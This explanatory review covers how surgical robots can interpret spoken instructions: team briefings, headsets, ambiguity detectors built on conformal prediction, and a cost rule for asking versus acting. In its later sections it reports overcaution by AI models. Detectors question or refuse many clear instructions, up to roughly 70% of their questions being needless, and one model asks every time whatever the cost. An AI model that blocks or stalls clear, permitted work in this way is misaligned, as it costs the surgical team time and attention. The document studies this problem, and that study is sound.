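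The reviews fit this reading fairly well. *Effect of the surgical safety checklist on provider and patient outcomes* (2022) covered 300 studies, only 38% of which described how teams went through the checklist. Those studies showed clearer benefits for communication, understanding of the case and safety culture than for complications and deaths. *Modifiable Perioperative Practices for the Prevention of Postoperative Complications After Cardiac Surgery* (2026) still links checklists to fewer complications and deaths, but it is a narrative summary of earlier work and doesn't settle the disagreement.

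A robot's designer can therefore expect a good briefing to prevent some misunderstandings, but should be much less confident that it will help patients do better, because agreeing on clamp names won't bring any of the gains that came from antibiotics.

*Maximizing Surgical Success by Aligning Interventions to Outcomes* (2025) reviewed 575 studies of surgical improvement. Education and policy mostly improved interpersonal outcomes such as culture, while changes to equipment, technology and standard procedures improved every kind of outcome. The review counted the direction of results and used broad categories, so it doesn't show how well any particular change would work. But it suggests that hospitals should build agreements into the instrument tray and the software where they can, rather than rely on people to remember them.

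AHRQ describes a tray for keyhole surgery that held 137 instruments, many of them unnecessary. Staff cut it to 54, which saved time and money because they had fewer instruments to count. Having fewer instruments would also help a robot understand spoken requests. If the surgeon never uses the straight clamp in a particular operation, leaving it off the tray is the simplest way to make "the clamp" unambiguous.

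### Noise, microphones and headsets

Agreed names don't help if the robot can't pick them up over background noise. Dickey's *Effect of noise on auditory processing in the operating room* summarises research by Way and colleagues that puts average noise in operating rooms at 65 decibels, with peaks of 120. Earlier studies suggest that speech has to be 10 to 15 decibels above the noise for listeners to understand 90% of it. At the average noise level, staff would have to speak at 75 to 80 decibels, but ordinary conversation in the operating room is nearer 70.

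Way and colleagues tested 15 surgeons with normal hearing by having them repeat the last word of recorded sentences. The surgeons listened in quiet, through a filter that imitated a surgical mask, with operating-room noise, and with classic rock added to that noise. The music brought the background to 74 decibels, louder than normal conversation. Errors became more likely as the sound grew more complex, and the surgeons generally did worse while also doing a dexterity task. The experiment didn't account for people raising their voices in a noisy room, so it may exaggerate the problem. Still, turning the music off before a robot starts work is one of the easiest improvements available.

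Noise makes a robot more likely to mishear people. If the robot asks its questions through a loudspeaker, it also adds to the noise, because it needs the same 75 to 80 decibels to be heard. A headset helps with both problems, since the robot can speak quietly into the surgeon's ear and the microphone is close to the surgeon's mouth. In open air, each halving of the distance between mouth and microphone raises the level of the voice by about 6 decibels. Moving the microphone from two metres away to about 12 centimetres would therefore add about 24 decibels, or somewhat less in a room with hard walls.

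Tsafrir, Janosek-Albright and colleagues (2020), in *The impact of a wireless audio system on communication*, tried headsets with human teams at a Michigan health system. They compared 68 robotic operations without headsets with 69 later ones in which the whole team wore them. After each operation, team members scored 14 questionnaire items from 1 to 10. The average total rose from 101.4 without headsets to 113.0 with them.

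The study did not randomly assign operations to use headsets, and the staff knew when they were wearing one. All 14 items improved, including morale, so some of the gain may be general enthusiasm for a new device. But the biggest improvements were in the items that headsets should affect. The score for hearing clearly rose from 7.2 to 9.0 and the score for not having to repeat oneself from 5.9 to 7.6, while morale rose by only half a point.

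Staff with headsets also reported less often that steps took longer than they should, but their operations were no shorter. Blood loss and complications didn't differ significantly either, with 6 complications in the group without headsets and 5 in the group with them. A trial of 137 operations could easily miss a modest effect on complications that rare. It is reasonable to conclude that headsets help people hear each other, but there is no sign yet that patients benefit.

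If each person's headset has its own audio channel, a robot's software can identify who is speaking, an advantage the trial did not measure. The software can then tell the surgeon's "yes" from a nurse's, but not whether the surgeon was answering the robot or the nurse. Headsets also don't help when people are occupied with something else. In the robotic operations that Sutkin, Steele and colleagues observed, people being busy disrupted conversation far more often than loud equipment did.

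### Fixed commands or free speech

A team could also restrict people to a fixed command vocabulary, so that the robot accepts only listed phrases such as "curved clamp" and "release vessel clamp". The alternative is free speech, where people word their requests as they like and a language model interprets them.

The hearing experiment offers some indirect support for a list. Half of its sentences made the last word easy to predict, and the surgeons heard those words significantly better. A short list similarly makes words predictable. It also lets the designer avoid pairs that sound alike, such as "clamp" and "clip". VISA, the voice assistant that transcribed "CT" as "city", would have had less trouble if "city" had not been a word it could output.

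A listener who expects certain words may hear them when the speaker said something else. A speech recogniser that has to choose from a list of commands will turn a cough or a remark to a colleague into the nearest command, unless it can also reject input. Negation is particularly dangerous, because software that only searches for the phrase "take the clamp off" will find it in "don't take the clamp off yet".

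The surgeon also has to remember the list during the most demanding parts of an operation, and perhaps learn another one at the next hospital. Surgeons who are used to short requests will gradually stop following it. No list covers everything, so a surgeon who wants the clamp held a bit higher, out of the light, may have no command for it.

Since neither approach is clearly better for everything, the choice should depend on how serious an error would be. Free speech suits requests for instruments from the tray, because a wrong clamp delays the surgeon by only seconds. For the few irreversible actions, a fixed phrase that people don't use in ordinary conversation is safer. If the surgeon says "take that off now" with the clamp on a vessel, the robot should ask rather than act. This is a design judgement, and the hearing test supports it only weakly because it involved people rather than speech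 recognisers.

### A briefing for the two clamps

The team could go through the following items during the existing pause before the first incision, when everyone is in the room and giving their names. The distances are examples, and the surgeon should set the real ones.

| Item | What the team agrees aloud |
|---|---|
| Names | "This is the straight clamp and this is the curved clamp. If I ask for 'the clamp', I want the curved one." |
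| Timing | "'Give me' means in my hand now. 'Get ready' means hold it over the tray." |
| Amounts and directions | "'A little' means one centimetre over the tray and two millimetres near the patient. 'Left' means the patient's left." |
| Who may command | "The surgeon can give any instruction. The scrub nurse can give instructions about the tray." |
| Always confirm | "The robot asks the surgeon before it opens any clamp on a vessel, even if the instruction is clear." |
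| Stop word | "'Stop' stops the arm. Anyone can say it, and you don't need to say the robot's name first." |

To check the names, the scrub nurse can ask for each clamp and see which one the arm points to. This tests how the robot interprets each name as well as whether it hears it correctly. The default for "the clamp" avoids a needless question on most days, but if the surgeon says "the clamp" and wants the straight one, the robot will bring the wrong instrument without asking. That risk is acceptable for something on the tray, but not for a clamp on a vessel.

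Default amounts should be small. If two millimetres is too little, the surgeon can say "a little more", but a movement that goes too far near tissue may damage it. The team also has to agree where "near the patient" begins, so that the robot applies the right default.

The robot uses headsets to identify who may command it, so if two people swap headsets, it will mistake each for the other. It also needs a new list of who has which headset when staff change shifts. The robot can act on an instruction about the tray that a trainee relays from the surgeon, but it should hear any instruction about the clamp on the vessel directly from the surgeon. The surgeon and anaesthetist should also agree beforehand that the clamp stays on until the anaesthetist says the patient is ready.

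The list of actions that always need confirmation should be short, because people stop listening to checks that come too often. It should include opening a clamp on a blood vessel but not fetching one from the tray. The team should not treat anything said in the briefing as advance permission. A surgeon who says "I'll want the clamp off after about 20 minutes" is describing a plan, and the repair may not be ready by then.

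The stop word has to work without a wake word. VISA missed its wake word about one time in nine, and a stop command that depended on it would fail just as often. People also say "stop" to each other, about suction for instance, so the arm will sometimes halt unnecessarily. A rarer word would avoid this, but a frightened person is likely to shout "stop" whatever the briefing said. Each person should try the stop word once while the arm moves slowly over an empty part of the table. This shows that the microphones work but says little about reliability, because a system that misses one command in nine would still pass ten tests in a row about 30% of the time.

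The team also has to keep the briefing from becoming a formality. Pereira, Cruz and colleagues, in *Safe surgery checklist*, pooled results from 43 studies and estimated that 22% of staff consider the surgical checklist a waste of time and 14% find it redundant, though the studies varied widely. In *Productive Complications*, Lingard warns that a high compliance rate doesn't show that a team briefed well and can breed complacency. One remedy is to replace questions that invite an automatic yes, such as "Instrument names agreed?", with ones the surgeon has to think about, such as "Which clamp do you mean by 'the clamp' today?" Amounts and directions that stay the same can go on the whiteboard, so the team discusses only what differs that day.

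AHRQ recommends keeping a log of problems that teams notice during operations. For a robot, the log could include every name it misheard and every question it had to ask twice, and the team could review these at the next briefing.

Some operations will start without a briefing, and the Nepalese audit suggests that teams are most likely to skip it in emergencies. The robot's software should record whether the briefing took place. If it didn't, the robot shouldn't reuse a different surgeon's defaults from the day before. It can use the hospital's standard names, ask which clamp the surgeon wants, and ask for a distance when someone says "a little". The same applies if a nurse adds a third clamp to the tray mid-operation, after a briefing that covered only two.

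## Detecting that an instruction is unclear

A briefing can't cover everything, so the robot also has to detect unclear instructions before its arm moves. The detection software can err by making the robot ask needless questions or fail to ask necessary ones.

### The words and the scene

Most speech recognisers can report a confidence for each word, which is roughly the estimated probability that the word is right. If "clamp" comes back at 0.4, the robot can ask the surgeon to repeat it. This check takes little extra computation, but it only catches mishearing. If there are two clamps on the tray, every word of "give me the clamp" may score 0.99 even though the instruction is ambiguous. Confidence can also be high when the word is wrong, since recognisers are biased towards words that are common in their training data. "City" is much more common than "CT", so the voice assistant VISA could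 have confused them without any drop in confidence. The robot also doesn't need to ask about every low score, because confusing "the clamp" with "a clamp" may not change its movement.

The robot can also count the objects that fit the words. *EarlyCommit* (2026), a study of robots that start to act before the speaker has finished, does this after each word in scenes of three to seven coloured objects. In one scene, as the speaker says "pick up the black block on the right", the number of objects that still fit goes 4, 4, 4, 3, 2, 2, 2, 1. A robot that asked "which one?" after "block" would interrupt a speaker who was about to specify. It should wait for the end of the instruction and ask only if more than one object still fits. However, the study's scoring software has a complete list of the objects in each scene, while a real robot relies on its cameras. If a swab hides the straight clamp,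 the robot will count only one clamp and won't ask which one the speaker means.

A robot usually has probabilities for the possible readings of an instruction. *AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025) describes a rule from earlier work in which the robot asks for clarification if the gap between its two most probable readings is smaller than a threshold. Suppose it gives the curved clamp 0.55 and the straight one 0.38, a gap of 0.17. It asks if the threshold is 0.2, but brings the curved clamp if the threshold is 0.15. The rule does not include a way to choose the threshold or to check whether readings given a probability of 0.55 are right 55% of the time.

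### Tone of voice

Speech recognisers keep the words and discard pitch, loudness and rhythm. *Spoken Language Interaction with Robots* (2020), a workshop report, gives the example of "oops", which can mean a small slip or a surprise that changes the whole plan, and sometimes only the tone distinguishes the two.

Sasu, Yamoah and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Speech Instruction Understanding and Disambiguation in Robotics via Speech Prosody*, tested whether the way an instruction is spoken can show which meaning is intended when the words are ambiguous. In one example, "Place the coke can beside the pringles on the counter," a pause after "can" suggests that the can should go next to the Pringles, while a pause after "pringles" suggests that the can is already next to them and should go on the counter. The researchers had 22 people record 35 instructions of this type in both senses. A small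 network used the text and the sound of each word to label which words named the goal and which only described something. GPT-4o then used those labels to choose between two plans.

The system chose the correct meaning 71.96% of the time. From the transcript alone it scored 50%, the same as guessing, because both spoken versions of an instruction contain the same words. The improvement is real, but the test was narrow. Each instruction has 44 recordings, so the 220 test recordings cover only five instructions. The speakers were all aged 18 to 22, and they knew which of two meanings to convey, whereas a surgeon who hasn't noticed the ambiguity has no reason to pause in a helpful place.

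Other work suggests that machines still miss much of what people hear in speech. *DEBATE* (2025) collected 1,001 ambiguous Mandarin utterances, each recorded by ten native speakers, and found that three leading speech models were far worse than people at recovering the intended meaning. *Towards the Vision-Sound-Language-Action Paradigm* (2026) describes a robot that processes sound directly. In one test, the robot lifts one of two identical bottles and hears feedback that always uses the same words, so it has to judge from intonation whether to keep that bottle or switch. A robot that works from a transcript could pass only by luck. Tone could help a surgical robot decide which interpretation to offer first, but a method that is wrong more than a quarter of the time can't replace asking the speaker.

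### Asking a language model

The simplest detector is a prompt that asks a language model whether the instruction is clear. Unless prompted, models seldom point out that an instruction is unclear. Yeke and colleagues found that the models they tested held back on only 2.6% of ambiguous requests. They also tested seven other types of flawed instruction, such as requests for missing objects or contradictory actions, and the best model held back on 39.0% of the 6,069 instructions overall. Adding an explicit policy on when to hold back raised the rate from 18.2% to 90.8% for Google's Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 and from 15.4% to 88.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini.

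These are large gains for a few lines of text. But every instruction in the test was flawed, so a robot that never acted would have scored 100%. The main results don't show how often the same prompt makes a model question a good instruction.

Models also differ in how readily they ask questions. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models 100 sessions each of office software tasks with missing information. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. These were software agents, not robots, but the result suggests that a supplier could change how often a robot asks by updating its model.

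Unlike a plain yes-or-no answer, conformal prediction lets the designer make the robot slightly more or less cautious.

### Conformal prediction, step by step

A designer can use conformal prediction to set the threshold from labelled examples so that the robot's list of plausible actions includes the one the surgeon wants at least, for example, 80% of the time.

1. **Collect labelled cases.** The designer gathers ten earlier instructions and records the right action for each. (Ten is far too few in practice.)
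2. **Score them.** The model gives each possible action a probability. Suppose the right actions got 0.95, 0.92, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.70, 0.60, 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10. Subtracting each from 1 gives scores of 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.55, 0.70 and 0.90. A high score means that the model thought the right action unlikely.
3. **Take a cut-off.** The designer adds one to the number of cases, multiplies by the target and rounds up: 11 × 0.8 = 8.8, which becomes 9. The ninth-lowest score is 0.70, so the robot will consider any action with a probability of at least 1 − 0.70 = 0.30.
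4. **Form the set.** For a new instruction, the robot lists every action that reaches 0.30.
5. **Act or ask.** If the list has one action, the robot does it. If it has several, the robot asks. It also has to ask if no action reaches the cut-off.

| Instruction | Curved clamp | Straight clamp | Something else | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Give me the curved clamp" | 0.91 | 0.06 | 0.03 | Brings the curved clamp |
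| "Give me the clamp" | 0.55 | 0.38 | 0.07 | Asks which clamp |
| "Give me the clamp", just after the surgeon used the curved one | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.04 | Brings the curved clamp |

The method works because the score of a new instruction from the same source as the ten old ones is equally likely to fall in any of the 11 positions above, below or between the old scores. It therefore falls at or below the ninth-lowest score in 9 cases out of 11, or 82% of the time. Using the eighth-lowest score would reduce this to 73%. These percentages hold even if the model's probabilities are inaccurate.

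Raising the target makes the robot ask more questions. At 90%, the cut-off moves to the tenth score and the robot considers any action with a probability of at least 0.10, so it also asks in the case in the last row of the table. At 95%, the cut-off would be the eleventh score, which doesn't exist, so the robot would have to list every action every time and would always ask.

### KnowNo and the price of meeting a target

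*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to use conformal prediction for robots that plan with a language model. Its system, KnowNo, has the model write four possible next actions, labelled A to D, and adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then picks a letter, and KnowNo uses the model's probability for each letter as its confidence in that option. Comparing the probabilities of whole sentences would work badly because they depend heavily on sentence length.

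The researchers calibrated KnowNo on 400 labelled examples. Labelling took about an hour and a half for single-step tasks and four hours for multi-step tasks. For multi-step tasks, they scored each sequence by the lowest confidence among its steps, so that the target applied to the whole task.

The researchers then tested KnowNo on real robots. In one test, an arm sorted toy food according to a person's tastes, only some of which it knew. In another, a mobile robot in an office kitchen got requests such as "place the bowl in the microwave" when there were both a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. The table compares KnowNo with Simple Set, which lists the most probable actions until their raw probabilities add up to a chosen total, and with a robot that never asks.

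| Test and method | Plans correct | Tasks completed | Help rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy food, KnowNo (target 75%) | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps |
| Toy food, Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps |
| Toy food, no help | 41% | 38% | 0 |
| Kitchen, KnowNo (target 85%) | 87% | 76% | 67% |
| Kitchen, Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% |
| Kitchen, no help | 62% | 51% | 0 |

KnowNo met its targets for planning and asked fewer questions than Simple Set needed for the same success rate. It still needed help at least once in 92% of the food-sorting trials. The researchers had deliberately made many tasks ambiguous, so ordinary work should need less help, but the results show that meeting the target doesn't guarantee that a robot will be pleasant to work with.

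Conformal prediction can make up for a poor model only by having the robot ask for help more often. The experiment with a weaker model, GPT-3.5, shows this best. GPT-3.5 tended to favour the options labelled D and E, whatever they were. KnowNo still got 87% of its kitchen plans right with this model, but the help rate rose from 67% to 86%.

### Separating an unclear request from an incapable robot

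KnowNo's guarantee assumes that the robot can carry out whatever it decides to do. If the surgeon says "take the clamp off" and the gripper can't fit around the handle, asking which clamp the surgeon means won't help.

Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, developed a method for this case called uncertainty-aware policy steering. The robot's control network proposes ten possible movements. A world model, which is a network that predicts what the cameras would see, works out how each movement would end. A vision-language model describes each ending in words, such as "The robot inserts the block into the back right hole." It then judges which description matches the instruction, with "none of the above" as an extra option. Conformal prediction turns its judgements into a set:

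- If the set contains one movement, the robot carries it out.
- If it contains several options, the robot asks what the person wants.
- If it contains only "none of the above", the robot asks a person to take the controls, and later trains on the correction.

KnowNo's fifth option resembles "none of the above", but it covers a plan that the language model failed to list rather than a movement that the robot can't produce.

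In one test, a robot that doesn't know whether the user is left-handed is told to "put the block in my dominant-hand side hole". If all ten proposed movements go to the right-hand hole, a model that simply compares descriptions will confidently choose that hole. Yuan and colleagues therefore have the model first list what the user might mean, with a probability for each. It then judges the options under each meaning, and the software adds up the results, weighted by those probabilities. If the model gives left-handedness a probability of 0.1, "none of the above" also gets about 0.1, because a left-handed user would want a movement that isn't among the ten.

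When an instruction allows two readings, the robot's set of interpretations counts as correct under the labels only if it contains both. A robot that guesses only one gets no credit, even if the guess is right.

The researchers calibrated the system on 80 cases and tested it on 40, with a target of 85%. The version that listed possible meanings reached the target with fewer questions than the alternatives. Without that step, the model was overconfident and conformal prediction produced large sets to compensate, so the robot asked too often. Step-by-step reasoning made this worse, often leading the robot to ask in nearly every case. On the real robot, asking raised success on ambiguous instructions by 15% compared with a similar system without calibration. With 20 ambiguous trials per task, that is about three more successes, so the idea is more convincing than the size of the gain. The method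 also depends on an accurate world model, because if the model wrongly predicts that the gripper will open the clamp, the robot won't discover that it can't until it tries.

### Harder tests and newer models

Ivanova and colleagues built AmbiK, a set of 1,000 pairs of kitchen tasks, to test detectors on more realistic requests. In one pair, the robot has to pour coffee in a kitchen that has both a ceramic mug and a glass mug. The clear instruction specifies "a ceramic mug", while the unclear one specifies only "a mug". Some unclear tasks don't call for a question because common sense is enough to resolve them. For example, a sensible assistant knows to toast bread in the toaster. The researchers calibrated KnowNo and two other conformal methods on 100 tasks and tested them on 800, using GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two small Llama models.

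The methods did badly, mostly asking about everything or about nothing, whether or not the task was clear. A plain prompt that had the model label its own answer "certain" or "uncertain" usually did better than the conformal methods at covering what the user wanted. Ivanova and colleagues are inconsistent about how often a method's set was larger for the unclear task in a pair. Their text puts all but one method below 10%, while their table has values up to 44%, which would still be poor. When they ran KnowNo on its own simpler tasks, it reached 79% success with a help rate of 80%, close to the original results, so the harder tasks are the more likely explanation for the poor results.

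Overconfidence probably explains the all-or-nothing pattern. If a model gives its top answer a probability of 0.99 nearly every time, the scores cluster near 0 (when it is right) and near 1 (when it is wrong), and the cut-off has to fall in one of these clusters. If it falls near 0, every set contains one action and the robot never asks, whereas if it falls near 1, every set contains almost all the actions and the robot always asks.

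More recent models have the same problem. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 4 31B, partly on instructions from AmbiK. Many current commercial models don't provide the probabilities that KnowNo uses, so Derner asked each model ten times whether an instruction was clear, ambiguous, impossible or unsafe, and counted the votes. All ten votes agreed on 74 to 98% of the calibration instructions, depending on the model and on whether it reasoned first.

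The votes gave the right label for 82 to 95% of the household test instructions. This task has four categories, which makes it harder than the one the older models failed at. However, when Gemma 4 answered without reasoning, 38 of its 199 unanimous "clear" votes were wrong, although Derner notes that some of the labels are debatable. Derner therefore asked the model for one more answer, rating how ambiguous, impossible and risky the instruction was on a scale from 0 to 1. A statistical model fitted to 432 labelled instructions then combined these ratings with the votes. The combined estimate was better calibrated than the votes alone, but it takes eleven model responses for every instruction.

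Reasoning helped Derner's models, which only had to classify the instruction, whereas Yeke and colleagues found that more reasoning made GPT-5.4 Mini hold back less often. Yeke's models had to write a plan, and the extra reasoning may have helped them find a way around the flaw. A designer would therefore do well to ask the model separately whether the instruction is clear before asking for a plan.

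Derner's tests used text only, with no robot, and the models are the cheaper ones in their families. Larger models may do better.

### Two tests with surgical instructions

The two tests on surgical instructions were much smaller, and both came from the same group at Nagoya University. In the study that gave "retract" as an example, Davila and colleagues had a language model rate each instruction's ambiguity from 0 to 10 under five prompts. One prompt has the model reason through the instruction step by step, and the others have it look for unclear wording, missing context, incomplete procedures and safety risks.

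The detector then compares the ratings with those of labelled clear and unclear instructions. For each group, it calculates an oddness score by adding the distance between the new instruction's average rating and the group's average to half the variance of the five ratings. The score therefore rises when the prompts produce more varied ratings. For example, if the ratings are 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 and the unclear group averages 6.5, the distance is 0.5 and the variance is 2.5, so the score is 0.5 + 1.25 = 1.75. If the score is too high for the clear group but not for the unclear group, the detector labels the instruction "ambiguous". If the instruction fits both groups or neither, the detector labels it "uncertain". The robot can ask for clarification in either case.

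Unlike KnowNo, this method applies conformal prediction to the labels "clear" and "unclear" rather than to actions, so the robot can detect that something is wrong but not what the alternatives are. A separate prompt has to generate the message to the surgeon, such as "Specify the location of the tissue to be cut".

The test had 20 clear and 20 unclear instructions:

| Model | Unclear judged correctly | Clear judged correctly | Overall |
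|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 11B | 16 of 20 | 12 of 20 | 70% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 17 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 82.5% |

The calibration set also had 40 instructions, and the paper never states that these were different from the 40 test instructions. If they were the same, the detector was calibrated on the test answers, and its accuracy on new instructions could be lower. The breakdown by type of ambiguity also doesn't add up, since it implies 16 correct detections instead of 17 for Gemma and 12 instead of 16 for Llama. It is therefore weak evidence that safety-related ambiguity, which each model detected in three of five cases, was among the hardest to catch.

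The group's other system uses the view of the operation to decide whether a request is clear. Davila, Colan and Hasegawa (2025), in *Affordance-Based Disambiguation of Surgical Instructions for Collaborative Robot-Assisted Surgery*, paired 180 scenes from videos of gallbladder removals with spoken-style requests. Given "cut", the system identifies the tools and tissue in view and checks a list of what each tool can do. The request may be clear if the only cutting tool in view is next to one piece of tissue. The system records whether the tool is missing, the action is invalid or the target is unclear, and uses conformal prediction to decide whether to proceed.

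The researchers tested it on 60 requests whose wording was ambiguous but whose meaning was clear from the picture. It resolved 35 of them (58.3%), left 9 ambiguous and flagged 16 as uncertain. A robot using it would have asked 25 unnecessary questions, compared with 60 for a robot that ignored the picture and asked about every request.

Here the system was calibrated on separate cases, the other 120 requests, which were either clear from the start or impossible to settle from the picture. The guarantee doesn't apply to the 60 test requests because it requires calibration and test cases to come from the same source. The results also have no category for requests that the system confidently misread, which is the error that matters most. Because the test included no truly ambiguous requests, it can't show how often the system would act when it should ask.

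### Why most questions would be needless

In the 40-instruction test, Gemma 3 correctly judged 85% of the unclear instructions and 80% of the clear ones, and only 4 of the 21 instructions it flagged were actually clear. These results look good enough to try, but half of the test instructions were unclear, a far higher share than a robot would normally hear. Ivanova and colleagues cite research in which clarifications made up about 4% of ordinary conversation and 11% of exchanges where one person instructs another. In the Swedish study of ventilator pauses, someone also had to correct or clarify something in 11% of cases. A reasonable guess is therefore that one in ten instructions to a robot would be unclear.

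Out of 1,000 instructions, the same detector would then produce these results:

| | Robot asks | Robot acts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unclear instructions | 85 | 15 | 100 |
| Clear instructions | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Total | 265 | 735 | 1,000 |

The robot would ask 265 questions, and 180 of them (68%) would be needless because the instructions were already clear. It would still act on 15 unclear instructions without asking. If only 4% of instructions were unclear, 85% of the questions would be needless.

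The share of needless questions could be higher, because the robot's best guess would sometimes have been right for an unclear instruction too. The estimate is also rough because it rests on 20 clear instructions. With 16 of them correct, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 58 to 92%, which would make 46 to 82% of the questions needless.

Catching more of the unclear instructions barely reduces the share of needless questions. Even if the detector caught all 100 unclear instructions, 64% of its questions would be needless. To bring that share down to 50%, it would have to judge more than 90% of the clear instructions correctly. Developers who want fewer needless questions should therefore concentrate on recognising clear instructions, which Yeke's benchmark leaves out.

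Newer models don't remove the difficulty. Derner's combined detector let the robot act on 72% of the clear household instructions, on average across the models. At that rate, the robot would question or refuse 252 of the 900 clear instructions. Even if it caught every unclear one, about 72% of its questions and refusals would be needless. Simply asking the models whether to execute, ask or refuse let the robot carry out 92% of the clear instructions, but led to more mistakes on the ambiguous, impossible and unsafe ones. Which method is better depends on how serious a mistake is compared with the inconvenience of a question.

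### When the guarantee fails

Conformal prediction guarantees that its set of possible answers will contain the right one at a chosen rate. The guarantee is mathematically sound, but it depends on conditions that can easily fail in an operating room.

A detector's guarantee holds only if new instructions resemble the calibration examples. A detector calibrated with one surgeon, one type of operation and two clamps on the tray has no guarantee with a different surgeon or a third clamp. In Derner's experiment, Gemma 4's unanimous "clear" votes were often wrong on household instructions, so a detector that relied on votes alone, tuned on similar instructions, asked about all of them. Derner then applied the same detector, unchanged, to instructions for a factory arm and a delivery robot. All 42 unanimous "clear" votes on these instructions were right, but the detector still asked about every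 one.

A conformal rule can still make good decisions when its guarantee no longer holds. Derner also moved such a rule to the new settings without recalibrating it, and it did about as well as the combined detector. But the designer could know that only after testing the rule in those settings.

The true rate also depends on the number of calibration examples. The promised rate is an average over all the calibration sets that a designer might have collected, so the true rate for any particular set can be lower. With a target of 85%, the true rate will usually be between 81 and 88% for 400 examples, 77 and 92% for 80, and 73 and 94% for 40. Ren and colleagues therefore chose a slightly stricter cut-off, so that 99% of possible calibration sets would meet the target. With 40 examples, the same precaution would require a much stricter cut-off, and the robot would ask many more questions.

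The target is also an average over all instructions. If nine in ten are clear, a robot could act correctly on all the clear ones, get every unclear one wrong without asking, and still meet a 90% target. A designer can avoid this by calibrating separately for clear and unclear instructions, as Davila and colleagues did, or for each type of action, but each group then needs enough examples of its own. Removing a clamp from a vessel happens far less often than handing one over, so there will be fewer examples of the action where an error does more harm.

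The guarantee still holds if the model is overconfident, but it may be nearly worthless because the robot may meet the target only by asking almost every time. KnowNo also assumes that its list of objects is complete and that people answer its questions correctly. Its kitchen robot chose the right plan 87% of the time but completed only 76% of its tasks. Calibration also requires someone who knows the right answer for every example. The surgeon who said "give me the clamp" knows what they meant, but a researcher who labels the transcript later may not be able to tell.

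A hospital using such a detector would probably need a few hundred of its own instructions, labelled by the people who gave them, and would need to recalibrate when the instruments or the model changed. Derner suggests monitoring two things between calibrations: how often the model's votes are unanimous, and how often people answer a question by confirming the instruction unchanged. If surgeons increasingly confirm their instructions unchanged, the detector is triggering too many questions. The robot can record both warning signs without any labelling, but nobody has tested them beyond Derner's own experiments.

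## Deciding whether to ask or act

A robot that detects an unclear instruction still has to decide whether to ask about it. Questions take time and attention, and some are more of a burden than the mistakes they would prevent.

### The cost rule

The choice depends on four quantities:

- p is the chance that the robot's best reading is wrong, as estimated by a detector like those described above.
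- q is the chance that the robot will still be wrong after asking.
- C is the cost of a wrong action.
- k is the cost of asking.

A robot can act on an instruction at once, or it can first ask the user a clarifying question or for explicit confirmation. Let p be the probability of a mistake if it acts at once, q the probability of a mistake if it asks first, C the average harm from a mistake, and k the burden of asking, measured in the same units as C. The expected loss is pC if the robot acts at once and k + qC if it asks, so it should ask when (p − q)C is greater than k.

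The clamps show how this works. The numbers are only illustrations, and for the vessel C converts bleeding into an equivalent number of seconds.

| | Handing over a clamp | Removing a clamp from a vessel |
|---|---|---|
| p, chance of being wrong | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| q, chance of being wrong after asking | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| C, cost of a wrong action | 20 seconds | 1,000 seconds |
| k, cost of asking | 6 seconds | 6 seconds |
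| Average cost of acting, pC | 4 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Average cost of asking, k + qC | 6.4 seconds | 8 seconds |
| Better choice | Act | Ask |

Over 100 handovers, a robot that never asks brings 20 wrong clamps and wastes 400 seconds. Always asking reduces the wrong clamps to two but wastes 640 seconds, mostly on questions. With the vessel, the robot is a tenth as likely to be wrong, but it should ask because a mistake is 50 times as serious.

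No single confidence threshold works for both cases. If a question removes nine tenths of the errors, as it does here, the robot should act without asking when it is at least 67% sure about the tray, but for the vessel it must be 99.3% sure. It is 80% sure about the tray and 98% sure about the vessel, so it should hand over the clamp without asking but ask before opening the one on the vessel. Any threshold that allows the first action also allows the second, and a threshold of 90% would get both decisions wrong.

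Derner sets different thresholds in CATWAY, the combined detector described earlier, by assigning a penalty to each kind of mistake. The penalty is 20 points for carrying out an unsafe instruction, 5 for an ambiguous one and 3 for an impossible one, compared with 1 for questioning a clear instruction. If the only doubt is whether an instruction is impossible, the robot acts when it is more than 67% sure that the instruction is clear. The threshold rises to 83% if the instruction might be ambiguous and 95% if it might be unsafe. Raising the penalty for an unsafe action from 20 to 100 moves the last threshold to 99%. The robot then asks more often without refusing more often, and the designer doesn't have to retrain anything.

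People may decide whether to ask a question in much the same way. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) proposes that they ask when their best available action risks a large loss compared with what they would do with full information. This is the rule with q set to zero, since full information leaves no errors.

### When answers are unreliable

A robot can still make mistakes after asking a person for help. In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) simulated a robot arm that had just failed at a task and could either act on its own diagnosis or ask a person what went wrong. They counted a wrong repair as 10 retries and a question as 3. A scripted person gave the right cause 80% of the time, an unhelpful reply 15%, and a wrong cause 5%.

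Suppose the robot's own diagnosis is wrong 60% of the time. After asking, it is wrong 14% of the time: 5 points come from wrong answers and 9 from unhelpful answers that leave it to guess. With a penalty of 10 for a wrong diagnosis and 3 for a question, asking reduces the expected error penalty by 0.46 × 10 = 4.6, so the robot should ask. If its diagnosis is wrong only 20% of the time, asking lowers that to 8% and reduces the expected penalty by 1.2, which is less than 3, so it should act without asking.

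The robot should also need less confidence to act without asking when the penalty for asking is higher. At a penalty of 1, it should ask unless it is at least 82% sure of its diagnosis. This threshold falls to 59% at a penalty of 3 and 24% at a penalty of 6, and at a penalty of 10 the robot should never ask.

Pathak and Krishna put these costs in the prompts of six small open vision-language models, and none adjusted how often it asked in the way the costs required. Qwen2.5-VL asked every time, whatever the costs, while Llama 3.2 asked in only 19 to 29% of cases. The models' stated confidence could not be used as p either. When shown camera images of failed grasps, Qwen gave its confidence as 50 every time and Cosmos-Reason2 gave 100 every time.

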